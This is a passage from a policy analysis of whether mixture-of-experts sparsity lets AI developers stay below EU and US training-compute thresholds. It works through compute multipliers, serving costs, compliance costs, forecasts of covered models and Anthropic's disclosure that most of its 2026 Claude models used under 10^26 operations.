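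Sparse models can make up for some of this weakness by writing out intermediate steps, which takes more computation per answer. Abnar and colleagues found that this helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters. Most leading models now reason this way before they answer, so the weakness may matter less in use than it did in those tests. Still, a law concerned with models' ability to plan cyberattacks would need a multiplier for that ability, and nobody has published one.

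### The room below the thresholds

With these figures, one can work out how much legal room sparsity creates. A sparse model needs the following compute to match a dense model trained with exactly as many operations as each threshold:

| Multiplier | To match a dense model at 10^25 | To match a dense model at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 7 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
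| 14 | 7 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^24 |

With a multiplier of 7, a sparse model just below the European threshold could be as capable as a dense one trained with 7 × 10^25 operations. A sparse model that matched a dense one at the American threshold would still exceed the European threshold. It would need a multiplier above 10 to stay below both thresholds.

The ratio of about 11.5 between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 is thus at the high end of what sparsity alone could explain.

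The room also depends on how much text a developer can use:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 | Tokens to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 51 trillion | 510 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 45 trillion | 450 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 4 trillion | 41 trillion |

The figure for Kimi K3, Moonshot's successor to K2, is based on the parameter count in *Kimi K3* (2026). The figures are upper limits for pre-training, because reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data can use part of the compute allowed under a threshold. Even so, a model with about 35 billion active parameters could train on more text than the 36 trillion tokens in the European Commission's largest example and stay below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It could hardly reach 10^26 FLOP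 through pre-training. A model with three times as many active parameters has much less room under the European threshold.

Training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 operations. By Moonshot's measurements, using 1 expert in 8 instead of 1 in 48 would have required 1.69 times as many operations to reach the same loss, or about 5 × 10^24. That is still below the European threshold, so the extra sparsity did not change the model's legal status.

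### When the baseline is already sparse

The multipliers of 3 and 7 apply to a switch from a dense design to a sparse one, which a developer can make only once. The Tencent study called mixture-of-experts the "consensus approach" in 2025. If nearly all leading models are sparse, the ordinary relation between compute and capability already includes the saving, and a new model gains an advantage from sparsity only by being sparser than its rivals.

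Activating 1 expert in 48 instead of 1 in 32 reduced Moonshot's training compute by a factor of only 1.15. With that saving, a developer could stay below the European threshold of 10^25 operations only if the model would otherwise have needed between 10^25 and 1.15 × 10^25. That range is smaller than the 30 percent error that the European Commission permits in compute estimates.

The old saving still matters, however, if lawmakers chose a compute threshold with dense models in mind. Sparse models near that threshold would then be more capable than lawmakers expected. Because everyone now builds sparse models, the capability reached at the threshold has risen for the whole industry, much as it would after any other improvement in training.

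Sparsity is only one such improvement. Kimi (2026) reports in its announcement of K3 that the model converts compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, released a year earlier. The gain comes from changes to the architecture, training methods and data together. From K2 to K3, the share of experts in use fell only from 1 in 48 to 1 in 56. At the rates measured for K2, that change alone would save about 5 percent of training compute. The share of active parameters rose slightly, from 3.1 to 3.7 percent.

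If progress continued at 2.5 times a year, a one-off multiplier of 3 from sparsity would equal about 14 months of progress, and a multiplier of 7 about two years. The 2.5 figure is one company's, for one pair of models, so the comparison is rough. Several years of general progress will weaken a fixed threshold more than the move from dense to sparse models did.

Training compute has also grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler. At that pace, a developer that switched to a sparse design with a multiplier of 7 would be back to its old number of operations in about 17 months. The saving keeps a model below the threshold only as long as the developer doesn't use it to train a more capable one.

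### Effective compute as a legal measure

A regulator could try to correct for all this with effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the developer's efficiency relative to a standard method. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than raw training compute but much harder to measure. For sparsity alone, effective compute is the number of operations performed times m, as with the adjusted compute discussed earlier.

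Whether Kimi K2 was legally covered would depend on the regulator's choice of m. With a multiplier of 3, its effective compute would be about 9 × 10^24, just below the European threshold. The Ling formula for 10^22 operations gives a multiplier of about 8 for K2's design, and an effective compute of 2.4 × 10^25. Extrapolated to the compute that Moonshot actually used, the same formula gives a multiplier of nearly 15, and an effective compute of 4.4 × 10^25. Moonshot would have good grounds to challenge any of these multipliers.

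More experiments would narrow the range, but they would have to be run at the scale where the law applies. To measure the multiplier of a sparse model at 10^25 operations directly, someone would have to train a dense model of equal quality, which would take 7 × 10^25 operations if the multiplier were 7. No company has much reason to train a model that large on a design it does not intend to use. Even if the dense design were agreed, the regulator would have to decide how much text to train it on and whether to compare the models by loss or by performance on particular tasks.

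A law that adjusted only for sparsity would be odd, because it would treat two equally capable models differently if their developers had saved compute in different ways. Moonshot reports that the optimizer it used for K2 (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) substantially outperforms the usual one on the same compute. Better training data can have a similar effect.

A full correction is difficult because operations spent on different stages of training do not contribute equally, according to a post Epoch AI wrote with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, scored 48 percent on a difficult science test, and o1 scored 77 percent, probably after additional training that used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Distillation, synthetic data and reward models also affect what a model can do, and their effects depend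 on one another. Nobody yet knows how to weight all these uses of compute in a single reliable total.

For improvements in pre-training alone, the post suggests a much simpler remedy: updating the threshold periodically. Sparsity fits this category well. If most leading models save compute to a similar degree, dividing the threshold by a typical multiplier has nearly the same effect as multiplying every developer's compute count, and the count stays easy to check. With a multiplier of 3, the new European threshold would still be slightly above the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

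A lower threshold would burden developers of dense models, who would reach it with less capable models than before. It would also cover more older models, the opposite of what Erben and colleagues advised. A regulator can use a multiplier to work out how much compute a sparse design saves, but not how capable a model has to be before it deserves closer oversight.

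## Why developers choose sparse designs

Sparsity can help a developer stay below a compute threshold, but it also makes models cheaper to train and run. Defenders of the thresholds can therefore argue that companies choose sparse designs to save money and would do so even if no law set a compute threshold. If they are right, developers should rarely choose sparsity in order to avoid the thresholds.

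Sparsity saves developers money when they run a model as well as when they train it. A developer trains a model once but runs it for every user, and a popular model soon uses more compute serving users than it did in training.

### What it takes to serve a model

Serving a model requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token the model reads or generates. Training takes about 6, so serving uses more total compute than training did once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 44 trillion tokens.

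Suppose that each of three models serves 100 trillion tokens over its lifetime:

| Model | Active parameters | Training compute | Compute to serve 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| Hypothetical dense model | 111 billion | 9.9 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (sparse) | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.4 × 10^24 |

Serving DeepSeek-V3 instead of Llama saves about 7.4 × 10^25 operations, more than either company used for training. Sparsity accounts for only part of that saving, so the hypothetical dense model is a fairer comparison. With a compute multiplier of 3 and the same training text, a dense model would need about 111 billion parameters to equal V3. Serving it would take 1.5 × 10^25 more operations than serving V3, and that difference is still over four times the compute used to train V3.

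Sparsity also reduces how much a chip has to read from memory. A chip must read a weight from memory before using it, and when it works for one person at a time, the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. All of a sparse model's weights have to sit in memory because the next token may need any of the experts, but the chip reads only the chosen ones. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters per token. The model can produce nearly 20 tokens per second on a personal computer with a suitable chip, while dense models of similar ability produce fewer than 10.

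A company with many users processes their tokens in batches, so that it reads each weight once and applies it to many tokens. This works less well for a sparse model, because the router spreads the batch over the experts and each expert receives only a fraction of the tokens. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nvidia, examines a Qwen model from Alibaba that uses 8 of its 128 experts per token. On Nvidia's GB200 chips, each expert needs about 1,400 tokens at a time before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck instead of memory. Because each token uses only a sixteenth of the experts, the whole batch has to contain nearly 23,000 tokens. (The calculation counts one byte per weight, but the 4-bit weights it assumes take half a byte, which lowers the figures to about 430 and 7,000.) Services that have to answer quickly often give each expert only a few hundred tokens at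 a time.

The usual solution is to spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip holds a few experts and receives tokens from all the users at once. According to DeepSeek's own account, reposted in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), this makes the batches larger and gives each chip fewer weights to read. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) adds that connecting more servers raises the output of each server as well as the total. Sparsity therefore most benefits companies with heavy traffic and a lot of hardware, which are also the most likely to train near a legal threshold.

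### Figures from working systems

In March 2025 DeepSeek published the figures for one day of serving V3 and R1. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, the system took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion. It could reuse stored results for 342 billion of the input tokens, which left 434 billion input and output tokens that needed new computation. At that pace, serving would use more compute than V3's training after about 102 days.

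DeepSeek put the day's cost at $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 per hour for each H800 chip, which implies it used about 1,800 chips on average. That day's 434 billion tokens took about 3.2 × 10^22 operations, a fifth of what those chips could do in a day at their 16-bit peak. Llama 3.1 405B would have needed 3.5 × 10^23 operations for the same tokens, more than twice what the chips could do. The company also calculated a theoretical profit margin of 545 percent, which assumes that every user paid R1's full price.

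Outsiders came close to DeepSeek's throughput. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 H100s whose eight-chip servers each generated 22,300 tokens per second. The cost was about $0.20 per million output tokens, a fifth of what DeepSeek charged.

Zhao and colleagues report that training takes 155 billion operations per token for V2, 250 billion for V3, 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 thus takes less computation per token to train than the Qwen model, despite having about nine times as many total parameters. They call lower training cost the primary advantage of the mixture-of-experts design.

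A more recent report from Nvidia, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), describes a model with 121 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. It generates text up to 2.2 times as fast as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and up to 7.5 times as fast as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, with comparable accuracy. Those rivals are sparse too, so the figures do not measure the gain over a dense model. Part of the gap to Qwen probably comes from a difference in number formats, because Nvidia ran Qwen in 16-bit arithmetic. The comparison does show that developers compete on the cost and speed of serving models once they have all adopted sparsity.

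### Whether the thresholds could be the cause

Mixture-of-experts models are much older than compute thresholds. Bruegel, a European economic think tank, dates the idea to 1991, when researchers were already short of computing capacity. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) traces the modern mixture-of-experts layer to a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google used the design in its translation model GShard in 2020. Google used it again in the Switch Transformer, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, in January 2021.

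President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. Two months later, European negotiators were still discussing thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, according to The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). Developers who designed models before then could not have known which threshold to stay below.

This history shows that the law was not the original cause of sparsity, but a company could still have adopted the technique later because of the law. A better test of developers' motives is whether they choose sparse designs even when doing so doesn't change their legal obligations.

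Many developers choose sparse designs even when they have little or no regulatory reason to. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B at the end of 2023, with 47 billion parameters, of which it uses about 13 billion per token. Mistral would have had to train it on 128 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. Even a dense model with 47 billion parameters would have needed 35 trillion, more than twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1 the following year, so Mistral had no threshold to worry about with either design. DeepSeek, which developed the sparse model V3, had little to gain from avoiding the American laws. Its theoretical revenue of $562,027 a day comes to about $205 million a year, well short of the $500 million at which the heavier duties begin, and training V3 took about a thirtieth of the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations.

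The same goes for developers far above the thresholds. The Future Society estimates that GPT-4, reportedly a sparse model, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the threshold the EU later adopted. A commentator in *my picture of the present in ai*, a LessWrong forum discussion, puts Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Spud at about 10^27. Neither company has published its model's architecture, but most observers assume both models are sparse. If so, sparsity did not keep them below the thresholds.

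Technical reports consistently give cost as the reason for choosing sparse designs. Elango and colleagues write that model design aims for the highest accuracy at a fixed inference cost. This stated reason is weak evidence of motive on its own, because a company trying to avoid regulation would not say so in a technical report. How developers used their savings is more informative.

Nvidia's team found a way to compress each token before sending it to the experts, which reduces both the data that chips exchange and the arithmetic in each expert. The team tested two versions. The first keeps the number of active experts the same, so the model performs fewer operations at about the same accuracy. The second uses more active experts, which brings the number of operations back to about its old level and makes the model more accurate. Nvidia recommends the second version and used it in its own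 models, although a developer that cared mainly about the operation count used in law would have preferred the first.

Hardware also explains much about the size of these models. *musings on reported cost of compute oct 2025* (2025), another LessWrong discussion, argues that the practical size of a model grows with the memory of the system that serves it. Servers with eight Nvidia chips have between 0.64 and 1.44 terabytes of memory, while a newer rack of 72 chips has 14 to 20. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 0.67 terabytes, so it fits on the larger eight-chip servers with some room for users' data. A developer who starts from the available memory and then limits the operations per token will end up with a sparse design without thinking about the law.

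### Models just below a threshold

If developers were limiting training compute to avoid the law, more models than expected should fall just below a threshold and fewer just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching and use it to study taxes, for example by looking for a cluster of reported incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI training compute, though there are some candidates for it.

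The most striking case is DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and 33 trillion training tokens. For pre-training, the simple formula gives 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12), or 9.7 × 10^24 operations, which is 97 percent of the European threshold.

This looks less suspicious once the rest of the training is added. The formula leaves out part of the attention calculation and post-training, in which DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding and then used them to teach a single model. If post-training took 20 percent of the total, as Erben and colleagues estimate for R1, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25. A company trying to stay below 10^25 would have left a margin of more than 3 percent. Whether the model counts as exceeding 10^25 may depend on whether the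 specialists' training is included or falls under the European Commission's exclusion for parent models in distillation. The specialists are versions of the same base model, so it is not obvious that the exclusion covers them.

A model can easily end up near a threshold by chance. Epoch AI names two earlier models just under 10^25 FLOP, Yi Lightning and Llama-3 70B. The Llama model is dense, and Meta released it in April 2024, more than a year before the EU's duties began.

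The best evidence at the American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer operations than that, some considerably fewer, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The total includes post-training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress. Anthropic does not publish its architectures, so outsiders can't tell how much sparsity contributed.

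Anthropic's behaviour does not suggest that it was deliberately staying below the threshold to avoid regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the limit for large developers to 10^25, a change McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most competitors. A sceptic could answer that a company has little to lose if its largest models already make it subject to the law. But Anthropic's compute totals were also low before California passed SB 53 in September 2025. Earlier that year, it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note reproduced by Simon Willison.

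With so few models, it would be difficult to test whether they bunch just below the threshold. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If models were spread at roughly that density per tenfold increase in compute, only about three would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26. Finding six there would be very weak evidence of bunching, especially since outsiders have to estimate most of the totals and could easily place a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

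Training runs can stop at a particular size for other reasons. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites the difficulty of coordinating a run across several sites, and reasoning methods that improved models for a fraction of the cost of more pre-training. A shortage of models just above a threshold could also mean that companies trained such models but did not release them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, acknowledge that regulation could make releasing the models it covers less attractive.

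Even clear bunching just below the threshold would not show that developers had used sparsity to stay under it, because a company that expects to exceed the threshold by 10 percent can stop training a little early. Stopping early would take far less work than redesigning the model and, if loss falls with compute at the typical rate used earlier, would raise a loss of 2 by only about 0.01. Bunching would point to sparsity only if it appeared after a law took effect and was stronger among sparse models than dense ones. A lack of bunching would not rule out the use of sparsity to avoid the threshold either, because a cautious company might stop 30 or 40 percent short to leave room for later training.

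### Nvidia's export chips

Companies have designed AI products around a legal limit before. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800 followed in 2023 as a substitute for the H100, with 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The department dropped the data-exchange limit in October 2023, which brought both substitute chips under the controls.

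Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 solely to avoid the restriction. They were worse than the A100 and H100, and Nvidia made them for the market where the restriction applied, while customers elsewhere continued to buy the originals. Developers of sparse models, by contrast, generally offer the same model everywhere, including in places with no compute threshold, and they use the design because it improves the product. If a company made a model sparser only for its European release, that would be much stronger evidence of avoidance.

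The stakes were also different for Nvidia, which could not sell chips above the export limits to China without a licence and so stood to lose most of a large market. Developers can still offer a model trained with more than 10^25 operations in the EU if they carry out the extra duties, so their incentive to stay below the threshold depends on what those duties cost.

### Compliance costs

The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that supports regulation, estimated these costs in December 2023. It assumed five extra staff for three months or more at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation that the developer has to repeat after failing the first, technical documentation, and a quality management system:

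| Training compute | Assumed investment in the model | Cost of complying | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The percentages make compliance look cheaper than it is, because the investment includes the full purchase price of chips that a company can reuse for its next model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives DeepSeek's reported cost for training V3 as $5.6 million. At the same cost per operation, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $17 million, and €1 million would be around 6 percent of that. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) associates the two thresholds with training runs of roughly $10 million and $100 million, so €1 million would be about a tenth of the training cost at the European threshold.

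The estimate also rests on the European Parliament's draft, which differs from the final Act. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a German government figure of about $600,000 up front and $100,000 a year after that, but this is for a high-risk AI system, which has different duties under the Act. None of these figures includes the cost of delaying a release, disclosing information that competitors could use, or giving a regulator more grounds for a fine. Companies may care more about these costs than about compliance salaries, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of them.

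Even so, €1 million is small compared with the cost of serving a popular model. If an equally capable dense model were three times as expensive to run, DeepSeek would have paid about $174,000 more per day at its traffic in early 2025, and the extra cost would have exceeded the compliance bill in about six days. The true difference may be smaller because chips run dense models more efficiently, but compliance would have to be many times more expensive to matter as much as serving costs.

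A developer that has no other reason to adopt sparsity would also have to pay for the switch. At the salaries The Future Society assumes, €1 million buys about eight months of work from five people. In that time they would have to rebuild much of the software for training and serving, and the resulting system would bring several continuing costs:

- **Memory:** the developer has to store every expert, including those that are idle most of the time.
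- **Communication:** for the Qwen model on GB200 chips, Elango and colleagues calculate that moving tokens between chips takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic when batches are large. Zhao and colleagues put the ceiling for V3 at 67 tokens per second for each user on an ordinary fast network, although a newer Nvidia rack could in theory reach about 1,200.
- **Uneven work:** users' questions may favour some experts over others. vLLM, an open-source project for serving models, warns that some chips can then stand idle while others process large batches.
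- **Reinforcement learning:** a small update can change which experts the router chooses, so the model may learn from an answer with different experts from those that produced it. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2025 that this made training unstable and changed its method to deal with it.

Large developers accept these costs because they save more on training and serving. A company that only wanted to avoid €1 million of compliance work would probably spend less by complying or by training a slightly smaller dense model.

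A company might also have mixed motives, choosing a sparse design for its lower cost and then setting the number of experts or training tokens with a legal threshold in mind. The law is most likely to influence the design at this stage, when the technical options are nearly equal and a small change is enough to stay below the threshold.

The economic reply is much weaker against the charge that thresholds miss models they should cover, because that charge does not depend on developers' motives. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Dean Ball argues against the thresholds from the same fact their defenders start from, that compute costs developers money even without regulation. The law firm Cravath also warned in 2026 that more efficient architectures could make thresholds based on operations unsustainable. Developers who are not trying to evade a threshold probably weaken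 it more than those who are, because cutting costs is a stronger and more constant incentive than avoiding the current duties.

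## Whether frontier models exceed the thresholds anyway

Another defence of the thresholds is that sparse designs save compute, whatever the developer's motive, but do not exempt frontier models from the law. The leading companies compete to build the best model they can afford, so they use the saved compute for further training, and their largest models exceed the thresholds anyway.

This defence can be tested without a compute multiplier, because it concerns actual training totals, which already reflect any saving from sparsity. A model trained with 10^27 operations far exceeds both the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and California's threshold of 10^26. A model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations exceeds only the European threshold, so the defence does not hold for it in California.

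### Counts and forecasts

In April 2025 Kumar and Manning cited Epoch AI estimates that about 30 publicly available models had taken more than 10^25 operations to train, and only 2 had taken more than 10^26. Six months later the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that outside analysts still estimated that only a few models had exceeded 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major companies would probably follow soon. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 assumed that other companies would follow.

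Kumar and Manning's own forecast runs to the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning started from the world's total AI compute. Training compute in Epoch AI's database had grown 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023, while another analyst projected growth of 3.4-fold a year for all AI work. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, for an average of about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would spend 40 percent of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to serving users, experiments and other work.

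The last step divided training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. If that pattern holds, rapid growth in total compute produces many large models, and more new ones exceed a fixed threshold each year.

In April 2025 the European threshold covered 15 times as many models as the American one, but the median forecasts for the end of 2028 differ by a factor of only two.

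These are not forecasts of how many models the law will cover. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, and might not treat an image generator as general-purpose. But the database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or costly to train, so it misses others. Companies that modify someone else's model could also become subject to the rules.

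More seriously for the defence, the forecast assumes a stable link between growth in total compute and the size of the largest models. A company with more chips can train a bigger model, but it can also train several moderate-sized ones and use the remaining chips to serve customers. Kumar and Manning account for these other uses only through fixed shares of compute. If better methods let leading companies improve their models without larger training runs, the number of models above 10^26 will grow more slowly than they expected. Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 suggests that this has happened at one leading company, although others may still be training many models above the threshold.

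### Estimating totals that companies keep secret

Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so most figures in this debate are outsiders' estimates. An analyst who lacks figures for active parameters and training tokens may still know roughly how many chips the company used and for how long, and can estimate compute from that. Failing that, the analyst can infer compute by comparing the model's performance with that of models whose training compute is public.

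Inferring a sparse model's training compute from its performance is risky, because a more efficient design raises performance at the same compute. Suppose a sparse model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and has a compute multiplier of 3. An analyst who compared it with dense models would infer 1.5 × 10^26 operations and wrongly place it above the American threshold. Such errors inflate the number of models that seem to be covered, and they are largest for the models that critics of the thresholds worry about.

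### Closed and open-weight models at 10^25

The defence is strong for the leading closed models at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 probably exceeded it already in 2023. Of the 2024 models in the data Kumar and Manning used, GPT-4o used the most training compute, an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if that estimate were three times too high, the model would still be above the threshold. Training runs at the leading companies have grown since then, and it would be surprising if any of their best current models were below the threshold.

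Open-weight models are much closer to the threshold. The table below applies the simple formula to models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba and adds an allowance for post-training of 20 percent of the total, as in the earlier estimate for DeepSeek's R1. The two token counts for Kimi K3 are assumptions. The lower is the count Moonshot used for K2, and the higher is the count DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

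| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute | With post-training | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 | below |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^24 | below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | uncertain |
| Kimi K3, low assumption | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | probably above |
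| Kimi K3, high assumption | 104 billion | 33 trillion | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | above |

With the same allowance for post-training, K3 would stay below 10^25 operations only if Moonshot had trained it on fewer than 13 trillion tokens, which is unlikely because Moonshot used more than that for the much smaller K2. Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5-122B uses only about 10 billion parameters per token, so training it on even 36 trillion tokens would have taken 2.2 × 10^24 operations. The largest open-weight models have therefore probably reached the European threshold, while popular models one size down are well below it.

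Sparsity probably does affect the legal status of some of these smaller models. With a multiplier of 3, a dense model as good as Qwen3-235B would have taken about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in pre-training alone, enough to cross the threshold.

Defenders can reply that these are not frontier models, and that the European threshold is meant to find models that match the most advanced ones. This reply is fair under the EU Act's definition, but it is weaker if a model can be dangerous without being among the best. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed, according to the text reproduced by AGORA.

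None of the open-weight models in the table comes near the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Including post-training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about an eighth of that amount, and K3 used about a quarter under the high assumption. The Carnegie Endowment found that DeepSeek's 2025 models didn't come near the threshold either, but added that in US government tests they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those weaknesses matter, but they depend on how a developer has secured a model and can occur as easily in a dense model as in a sparse one.

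### Claude models below 10^26

The strongest evidence against the claim that frontier models exceed the American threshold anyway is Sam McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. McCandlish, as quoted in the thread by backslashN, said that some of these models "have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and concluded that rules starting at 10^26 can miss powerful models.

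Anthropic's statement is better evidence than any outside estimate because the company knows its own compute totals. Anthropic has little to gain by understating them because, although the statement supports the lower threshold it recommends, that threshold would cover more of its own models.

McCandlish did not say which models were below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on the forum LessWrong, replied in the same thread that "most" allows for important exceptions. Nesov guesses that the models Mythos and Fable took more than 10^26 operations to train and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. That would leave Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below the threshold.

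If Nesov is right, the defence is partly correct. Anthropic's strongest models would be above the threshold, making the company a frontier developer under SB 53, and its revenue would subject it to the heavier duties. But the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires incident reports only for frontier models. Anthropic would not have to report a serious incident involving one of the smaller Opus models, even though that model may have been among the best on the market when it came out.

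It is unclear whether McCandlish's figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, or how Anthropic counts a model that starts from an earlier one. Nesov suspects that Anthropic continues to train the same base model through several releases, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the outputs of Mythos, a larger model. If so, much of the compute behind Opus 4.8 went into training Mythos and may not be included in Opus 4.8's total. A newcomer with compute equal to that total, but without Mythos, could not expect to produce an equally good model.

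McCandlish credits better algorithms, which could mean sparser designs, better training data, a better optimizer, more effective reinforcement learning or a mixture of these. The statement therefore supports the claim that the American threshold misses some models it should cover, but it does not show that sparsity is the reason.

### Nesov's reconstruction

Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 models illustrates how much outsiders have to assume. Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed that their initial training took about 3 × 10^26 operations. Afterwards Nesov revised several assumptions at once:

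| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Pre-training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The revised total is 6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12). Nesov estimates the number of active parameters from the price Anthropic charges for the model. That price and an assumed profit margin give an estimate of what a token costs to serve. An assumption about how efficiently the chips run then gives the number of parameters the company can afford to use per token. Nesov had assumed an efficiency of 60 to 70 percent but now considers 40 percent more likely, which lowers the estimated number of active parameters.

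The new figure is physically plausible. Nesov associates it with about 25,000 Nvidia H100s, which would perform 7.3 × 10^25 operations in about 85 days at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. Leading training runs usually take two to four months. But Nesov chose the revised assumptions to fit McCandlish's statement, so the result does not independently confirm it. The estimate fell to a quarter of its former size after one public remark, which is also a reason to be cautious about similar estimates for other companies.

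In his revised guess, Nesov assumes a mixture-of-experts model with "8x sparsity". If this means that the model uses an eighth of its parameters per token, it has 3.6 trillion in total. The formula from Ant Group's Ling team gives a multiplier of 3.6 for a model that uses an eighth of its experts. A dense model of equal quality would then have taken about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the American threshold. Any multiplier above about 1.4 would put the dense model over the threshold.

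On these assumptions, sparsity would explain why some of the world's best-selling models are below the American threshold. But Nesov assumes that the models are sparse, and the multiplier comes from much smaller experiments. The calculation shows only that a moderately sparse design could have had this effect.

The same comment contains a rougher guess about more capable models. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the training methods that became available in 2026 are about three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with about 10^26, which is the American threshold. Nesov expects the next, larger Anthropic model to take around 1.5 × 10^27, which would keep the company's best model well above the threshold. The defence can therefore remain true of the newest model even after it becomes possible to train a model as capable as last year's with less compute than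 the threshold.

backslashN considers McCandlish's figures bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large amounts of compute, because unmonitored groups may soon be able to train powerful models. Nesov answers that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. A threshold of 10^26 may still catch most models with these capabilities for now if they appear only in models like Fable, but it already misses some if the Opus 4 models have them.

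Anthropic did not present training compute as the best measure of progress. On the same day, its chief science officer published the company's record of pre-training loss and discussed using loss to limit frontier development (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

### The OpenAI incident and SB 53

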